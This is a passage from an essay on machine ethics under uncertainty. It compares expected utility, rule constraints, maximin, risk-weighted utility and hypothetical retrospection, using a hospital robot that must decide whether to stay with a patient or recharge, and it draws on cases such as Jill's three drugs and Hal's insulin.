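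Her agent already has another threshold, in the rule against pushing people, which blocks a step only if a neural network rates the risk above 0.8. This causes no trouble in a world where every collision pushes someone in. But if the designers retrained the network in the random world, it would presumably rate the risk at about 0.5, and the rule would no longer stop the agent from walking into people.

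### Planning with the rule in view

Another of Dargasz's experiments shows why a designer shouldn't simply add a rule to a finished plan. In this version, a person who never moved was blocking one of two bridges. The agent first learned its delivery route without the rule against pushing, and chose the blocked bridge because it was shorter. Once the rule was in force, the agent kept trying to enter that bridge and made no deliveries in 1,000 runs. When it learned its route with the rule in place, it used the other bridge and delivered the package every time.

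Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein build this idea into their definition of an ethical machine. On the account in *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities*, by Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein, a moral principle ρ classifies each complete policy π as moral or immoral, and the machine solves the problem

maximise V(π) subject to ρ(π)

where V(π) is the policy's value for the task. The deontic filter judges one decision at a time, whereas this method judges everything the machine would do in every state. Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021), in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, offer versions of the principle based on divine command theory, prima facie duties and virtue ethics. They tested the method in driving simulations and in a study with experts in planning and robotics, and report that it was accurate and usable.

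Finding the best policy that obeys a rule can be difficult when a machine has to learn by trial and error. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) expresses the rule in deontic logic, a formal language for obligations, and presents a method that improves the policy step by step while obeying the rule. Makarova and Abbas show that the method reaches a local maximum, where no small change would improve the policy, though a very different policy might be better. They tested it on sample Markov decision processes.

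On the ward, the principle could require that the robot never leave a patient whom it could resuscitate. If the planner includes this rule from the start, it takes into account that a robot with little power may have to strand itself in the next emergency. That counts in favour of keeping power in reserve, even without a separate hospital policy. The deontic filter leads to the same behaviour only if the expected utilities in its fourth step are calculated on the assumption that the robot will obey the rule later. If they are calculated as though the robot could always leave a patient to recharge, they will understate the danger of a low battery, and the robot will end up in R1 without enough power more often than necessary.

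## Would a different decision rule do better?

Penalties and fixed rules leave the expected utility formula in place. A designer could replace it with another way of ranking options whose outcomes are uncertain, but none of the main alternatives reliably keeps the robot in R1 unless the designer also adds a duty to stay.

### A doctor with three drugs

Any replacement rule should at least get the easy cases right. Jackson (1991), in *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection*, gives a standard example. Jill, a doctor, is treating John for a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve it without completely curing it. One of drugs B and C would cure it completely and the other would kill him, but Jill cannot tell which is which.

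Almost everyone thinks Jill should prescribe drug A, and maximising expected utility leads to the same choice on any sensible figures. Suppose a complete cure is worth 10, relief is worth 8 and John's death is worth −10,000. If relief is certain, drug A has an expected utility of 8, while B and C each have an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10,000 = −4,995.

The case rules out always choosing the option most likely to turn out best. Drug A is certain not to be the best drug, while B and C each have an even chance, so this rule excludes A. The rule wouldn't keep the robot in R1 either. In the worked example, charging has a 0.44 chance of leading to fewer deaths than treating, a 0.12 chance of leading to more, and otherwise leads to the same number.

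Not every philosopher accepts the verdict about Jill. In *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness*, Mason (2013) reports that Fred Feldman discusses a similar case and insists that the right act is the one that would in fact have the best result. Mason disagrees, but she also thinks the example is not an argument on its own. A robot's designer can set this dispute aside, because Feldman's answer doesn't help someone who can't tell B from C.

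### Judging options by their worst outcomes

Under maximin, an agent chooses the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Jill would prescribe drug A, because at worst it would leave John with his skin complaint.

Maximin ranks the two options in R1 equally, because the worst outcome of each is three deaths. If the robot stays, the resuscitation may fail and both later patients may then die. If it charges, the patient in R1 dies and both later resuscitations may fail. The probability of three deaths is nevertheless 0.049 if the robot stays and 0.0049 if it charges. If the designers also count a flat battery as a loss, however small, the worst outcome of staying becomes slightly worse, and maximin then favours charging solely because of the battery.

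Because maximin ignores probabilities, it can also make the robot far too ready to leave. Suppose resuscitation always works, and each of the two later patients has only a one-in-a-million chance of needing it. The worst outcome of staying is two deaths and the worst outcome of leaving is one, so under maximin the robot leaves a dying patient to guard against two emergencies that will almost certainly never happen.

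Maximin is more reasonable when nobody knows the probabilities. Mason describes an example by Holly Smith in which a doctor, Harry, must choose between three treatments. He knows that each might cure his patient, but that at worst the patient could lose a foot from one, the left hand from another, and the right hand, the most serious loss, from the third. Without probabilities, he might sensibly choose the treatment that risks the foot. But a colleague then tells him that this treatment doesn't have the best prospects, so even here maximin can lead to a choice that a better informed doctor would reject. The robot's probabilities are well founded, so this reason for using maximin doesn't apply to it.

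Mason also suggests that maximin may sometimes be the more moral strategy when risks fall disproportionately on one person or group. This points to a version of the rule that compares people's prospects instead of outcomes. If the robot leaves, the patient in R1 has the worst prospects, because that patient is certain to die. If it stays, the later patients have the worst prospects, each with a 0.7 risk of death. On this version, the robot should therefore stay however many later patients share that risk. Frick's theory had the same difficulty.

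### Giving more weight to bad outcomes

The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a compromise between maximin and expected utility in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). Her theory allows a cautious person to give bad outcomes more weight than their probabilities alone would justify. To apply it, we rank an option's outcomes from the worst, *x*₁, to the best, *x*ₙ, and calculate its risk-weighted expected utility:

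REU = U(*x*₁) + *r*(P(*x*₂ or better)) × [U(*x*₂) − U(*x*₁)] + … + *r*(P(*x*ₙ)) × [U(*x*ₙ) − U(*x*ₙ₋₁)]

The calculation starts with the utility of the worst outcome, since the agent is certain to get at least that much. It then adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function *r* of the probability of getting at least that much. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the result is ordinary expected utility. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², a half chance of an improvement counts for only a quarter of its value, so the agent is cautious. Jill still prescribes drug A, since caution makes B and C even less attractive.

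For the recharge case, let utility be minus the number of deaths, with no penalty for a flat battery. The table shows the probability of each number of deaths.

| Deaths | If the robot treats | If the robot charges |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.081 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.387 | 0.865 |
| 2 | 0.483 | 0.130 |
| 3 | 0.049 | 0.005 |

With squared probabilities, the scores are:

REU(treat) = −3 + 0.951² + 0.468² + 0.081² = −1.87

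REU(charge) = −3 + 0.995² + 0.865² = −1.26

The ordinary expected utilities are −1.50 for staying and −1.14 for charging, so a cautious rule widens charging's lead from 0.36 to 0.61. Staying is riskier for the ward as a whole because it could lead to no deaths or to three, while charging will most probably lead to exactly one.

For the robot to stay with the patient in R1, the designer would have to make it risk-seeking. If *r* is the square root of the probability, treating scores −1.06 and charging −1.07, because the robot gives much more weight to the 0.081 chance that nobody dies. A hospital could hardly defend that choice by saying its robot was designed to seek risk.

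Counting lives saved instead of deaths can change the robot's choice. When lives saved are counted, treating offers a 0.9 chance of one rescue, while charging offers a 0.86 chance of at least one and a 0.40 chance of two. With squared probabilities, charging still scores higher, by 0.90 to 0.81. With cubed probabilities, treating scores higher, by 0.73 to 0.71, so the robot stays, though it would leave if it counted deaths. Under expected utility, the two ways of counting always give the same answer, since they differ only by the number of people who fall ill, which the robot can't affect. Deaths are the better measure for a cautious hospital, because a patient who never falls ill is as much alive as one the robot rescues, and counting only rescues hides the risk to patients it can't reach.

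### Looking back from each possible future

In *Hypothetical Retrospection* (2007), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposes a decision procedure that doesn't use a formula to combine values and probabilities. He objects that expected utility leaves out consent, justice and whether people took a risk voluntarily. He also finds it unstable, because people stop relying on it when something goes wrong. After a fatal accident, a company usually admits that it should have done more or blames somebody else, and seldom says that the deaths were an acceptable part of maximising total utility.

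This may only show that companies avoid a defence that sounds callous. But the hospital would certainly face such questions if its robot left R1, and under Hansson's procedure decision-makers consider them beforehand. They imagine each way the future could develop and, looking back from each one, ask whether the decision was morally acceptable. They must judge it by the values they hold now and the information they had when they decided. They must also consider everything that happened along the way as well as the final result.

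These restrictions separate hypothetical retrospection from avoiding regret. Someone who declines to invest in a risky company may regret it when the shares soar, yet still recognise that the decision was right given what they knew. A factory owner who installs an expensive fire alarm that never goes off can defend the purchase because there might have been a fire. If there is a fire, the owner can defend not having bought a far more expensive sprinkler system, because a fire was unlikely and the cost would have ruled out other investments.

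Hansson's rule is to choose an option that is acceptable from every future viewpoint. If there is no such option, the agent should choose the one for which the largest value of *f*(*a*, *v*) across all viewpoints is smallest, where *f*(*a*, *v*) is how far option *a* violates moral requirements as seen from viewpoint *v*. This resembles maximin, except that each value of *f* already takes into account the probabilities known at the time.

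In R1, leaving is hardest to defend if nobody else falls ill, because the patient has then died for nothing. The probability of this is 0.09. Staying is hardest to defend if the resuscitation fails and both other patients die. In either case, the hospital can reply that the outcome was unlikely. Under Hansson's procedure, the hospital has to prepare both defences, but it has no way to measure which is worse. Hansson presents the procedure as an aid to moral argument, but a robot needs something more definite.

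### Two questions for a machine

Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*, turn the procedure into a program. For every possible outcome of every action, the program generates an argument that it was acceptable to take that action, given the probability of that outcome. It then compares arguments for different actions. An argument for one action "attacks" an argument for another if the answer to both of these critical questions is yes:

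- Did the other action's outcome violate a moral principle that this action's outcome did not?
- Was the other action more likely to violate that principle?

When the principle is to maximise utility, the program compares the utility of the two outcomes and the expected utility of the two actions. An attack means the agent could have avoided the violation and had reason to expect the alternative to be better. The program looks for an action none of whose arguments are attacked. If there isn't one, it chooses the action whose attacked outcomes have the lowest total probability, a total the researchers later call the action's non-acceptability.

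If Jill prescribes B and John dies, the argument for B is open to attack, because drug A would have kept him alive and had the higher expected utility. If she prescribes A, the argument for A is not open to attack, even if B would have cured him, because B had the lower expected utility. Drug A therefore has a non-acceptability of 0, while B and C each have at least 0.5.

Kolker and colleagues test the program on an automated university library. A student is revising the night before a test, and the library's records show that all the other students borrowed the same book. The library can recommend the book, which means using the other students' data, or not. If it does, there is a 0.6 chance that the student uses the book, which raises the student's chance of passing from 0.3 to 0.7. There is also a 0.05 chance that the other students find out the library used their data.

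If only passing the test matters, the library recommends the book, because that raises the student's overall chance of passing to 0.54. If passing is worth 1 and being found out is worth −5, the library keeps quiet, because recommending has an expected utility of 0.54 − 0.25 = 0.29 and keeping quiet has 0.30. Kolker and colleagues then count only the value of passing again, but add a rule against misusing data. The library still keeps quiet, because every argument for recommending the book is now attacked, while the only attacked argument for keeping quiet is the one in which the student fails, which has a probability of 0.7.

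### Hal, Carla and the insulin

A robot usually has to plan several steps ahead. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) extends the program to whole policies. Its algorithm first discards any policy if another does at least as well on every moral consideration and cost, and better on at least one. It then compares the remaining policies by their possible histories. Designers can also rank moral theories, so that a lower-ranked theory cannot be used to attack a policy that a higher-ranked theory favours.

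They illustrate the method with a dilemma from the legal philosopher Jules Coleman. Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin through no fault of his own. His neighbour Carla has some, but he doesn't have her permission to enter her house and take it. In the simplest version, Hal's next supply is two hours away, and he has a 0.6 chance of dying in each hour he waits. If he takes Carla's insulin, there is a 0.6 chance that both live, a 0.15 chance each that only Hal or only Carla dies, and a 0.1 chance that both die. With each death scored at −10, taking the insulin has an expected utility of −5 and waiting has −8.4.

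In the version used for the experiments, Hal's next supply is 200 minutes away, and he can act every ten minutes. He has a 0.6 chance of dying in each ten-minute step without insulin and a 0.2 chance of being caught on the way to Carla's house. Once he has taken her insulin, Carla has a 0.1 chance of dying in each step. The table shows the policy chosen under different theories. One theory considers only Hal's welfare, another considers only Carla's, and some runs also include a rule about stealing.

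| Theories and ranking | Hal's expected utility | Carla's expected utility | Non-acceptability | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hal and Carla equal | −8.93 | −1.10 | 0.109 | Take the insulin |
| Carla above Hal | −10.21 | 0 | 0 | Wait |
| Hal above Carla | −8.93 | −1.10 | 0 | Take the insulin |
| Hal, Carla and a ban on stealing, all equal | −8.93 | −1.10 | 0.237 | Take the insulin |
| Hal and a rule allowing theft with compensation, both above Carla | −8.93 | −1.10 | 0.147 | Take the insulin and leave as much money as possible |

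The ban on stealing makes the theft harder to defend but doesn't prevent it, whereas in the library the rule about data changed the decision. Designers who want the hard guarantees that Baum and colleagues ask for would have to rank such a rule above everything else. Kolker and colleagues suggest that allowing compensation made the theft easier to defend, since the non-acceptability is lower in the last row than in the row above. But Carla's welfare also ranks lower in the last row, which may explain part of the difference.

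If we rank the theories, Huemer's problem with absolute priorities returns. When Hal's life ranks above Carla's, any chance of saving him justifies putting her at risk, and when hers ranks higher, he may not expose her to any risk. In 2023, Kolker and colleagues noticed a similar problem when they let designers treat some goods as immeasurably more valuable than others. A program that ranks a holiday above any number of apples would give up a lifetime's supply of apples for a tiny chance of the holiday.

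The method is also slow on large problems, because the number of possible histories can grow exponentially. Kolker and colleagues therefore recommend their algorithm for small problems that need careful ethical scrutiny. The insulin case has only 286 combinations of state and time, and every run took less than a tenth of a second. The recharge case is small enough to work through by hand.

### Retrospection in R1

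Suppose first that the only moral theory is utilitarian and that each death counts as −1. Charging has the higher expected utility, so none of its arguments are attacked. Staying is indefensible whenever two or more people die, because charging had better prospects and could have led to just one death. The probability of two or more deaths is 0.483 + 0.049, or about 0.53, so the robot leaves to recharge.

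When the program's only theory is a single utility function, it makes the same choices as maximising expected utility would. An attack based on utility can come only from an action with higher expected utility, so the action with the highest expected utility is always safe from attack. Any action with lower expected utility has some outcome that is worse than some outcome of the best action, which leaves it open to attack.

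We can now add a duty never to leave a patient whom the robot could treat. Charging breaks this duty in every outcome, and staying never does. The table shows the total probability of outcomes under attack for each combination of theories.

| Theories and ranking | Treat | Charge | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility only | 0.53 | 0 | Leave |
| Duty only | 0 | 1 | Stay |
| Both, ranked equally | 0.53 | 1 | Stay |
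| Duty above utility | 0 | 1 | Stay |
| Utility above duty | 0.53 | 0 | Leave |

The robot stays only if somebody has entered the duty and has not ranked it below utility. The program then works much like a fixed rule. Its answer can't justify the duty, because a designer who entered different theories would have got the opposite answer.

Even when the two theories rank equally, the number of lives at stake hardly matters. If a hundred later patients were certain to need help, every outcome of either option would be open to attack, and the options would tie with a non-acceptability of 1. Non-acceptability measures only the probability that a decision will turn out to be indefensible, not the degree. Hansson's rule for dilemmas is better in this respect because it compares degrees of violation, though he leaves people to judge the degrees.

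The wording of the duty matters too. Suppose it instead requires that no patient in need goes without treatment. Charging is certain to break this duty, and staying breaks it with probability 0.91, so the robot still stays. If both later patients are certain to need help, both options are certain to break the duty, and the robot leaves because charging has the higher expected utility. Both verdicts seem reasonable, but if each later emergency has a probability of 0.99, the robot stays, because the second critical question is only about which action is more likely to violate the duty, and a negligible difference is enough.

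There is a further problem with how the 2025 paper calculates non-acceptability. In words, Kolker and colleagues define it as a probability, but their formula counts attacks:

N(π) = Σ P(*h*) × (number of attacks on *h*)

Here π is a policy and *h* is one of its possible histories. In the table above, this formula would give larger numbers in some rows but the same choices. In other cases, it can favour an option because that option has become less reliable. Suppose treatment in R1 is certain to work and three later patients are certain to need help, with utility and the original duty ranked equally. If the later rescues are also certain to work, each option has one outcome and one attack against it, so they tie. If each later rescue has a 0.1 chance of failing, charging has two possible outcomes with fewer than three deaths. Each produces an attack on staying, so staying scores 2 while charging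 still scores 1, and the robot leaves to charge.

### The price of giving up expected utility

The best-known argument for keeping expected utility is that people who abandon it can be exploited. Suppose a rescue robot measures utility in lives saved and squares probabilities, as a cautious follower of Buchak might. It is equally likely to be needed at a flood or a fire. At the flood, it will save three people whatever it does. At the fire, it can use a safe method that saves two people for certain, or a bold one that has a 0.8 chance of saving three and otherwise saves nobody.

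| | Safe method | Bold method |
|---|---|---|
| Before the robot knows where it is going | 2 + 0.5² × 1 = 2.25 | 0.9² × 3 = 2.43 |
| Once it knows it is going to the fire | 2 | 0.8² × 3 = 1.92 |

The robot plans to use the bold method but switches to the safe one if it has to go to the fire. A supplier could exploit this by giving the robot equipment for the safe method and charging a small fee to exchange it for the bold equipment. If the robot goes to the fire, it pays again to change back. If it goes to the flood, the exchange has made no difference. Philosophers call a series of trades like this, in which the robot pays for nothing either way, a money pump. A robot that maximised expected utility would prefer the bold method throughout, by 2.7 to 2.5 before it knew where it was going and by 2.4 to 2 at the fire.

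Hypothetical retrospection has a similar weakness, because how acceptable an option is depends on what else is available. Suppose a robot must choose how to divide its time between patients A and B, whose survival counts as two equally ranked moral considerations. The plans give these independent risks of death:

| Plan | Risk to A | Risk to B |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Y | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Z | 0.2 | 0.9 |

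If only X and Y are available, X is indefensible if A dies, which has probability 0.5, and Y is indefensible if B dies, which has probability 0.4, so the robot chooses Y. If Z becomes available, Y is no longer the best plan for either patient, so it is indefensible if anyone dies, which has probability 0.58. The probability of being indefensible stays at 0.5 for X and is 0.9 for Z, so the robot switches to X. Someone who repeatedly offered and withdrew Z could charge the robot for each switch, although the robot would never choose Z.

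Defenders of these rules have several replies. One is that an agent that foresees its own change of mind can refuse the first exchange. The rescue robot would know that it would use the safe method at the fire, so it would keep the equipment it had. This stops the supplier from profiting, but the robot still can't carry out the plan it prefers, and it would pay for a lock to stop it from changing its mind.

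The philosopher Edward McClennen recommended resolute choice, adopting the best plan at the start and sticking to it. The economist Mark Machina argued in 1989 that someone who rejects expected utility may still treat past risks as relevant. On his view, the robot at the fire may take into account that it could have gone to the flood, and so continue to prefer the bold method. Both replies make the robot consistent, but its choice at the fire then depends on a flood it can no longer attend.

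The money pump matters mainly as a sign that a robot's plans may conflict with its later choices, since ordinary wards don't have suppliers trying to exploit their robots. Maximising expected utility doesn't guarantee consistency either if the utilities change over time, as they did for the robot whose penalty applied only to abandoning a patient in the present.

Resolute choice would also make it harder to defend staying with R1. Suppose the only available rules are to recharge or to treat whoever falls ill first. If the robot adopts the rule that patients with equal risks prefer on arrival, and sticks to it, it will leave R1.
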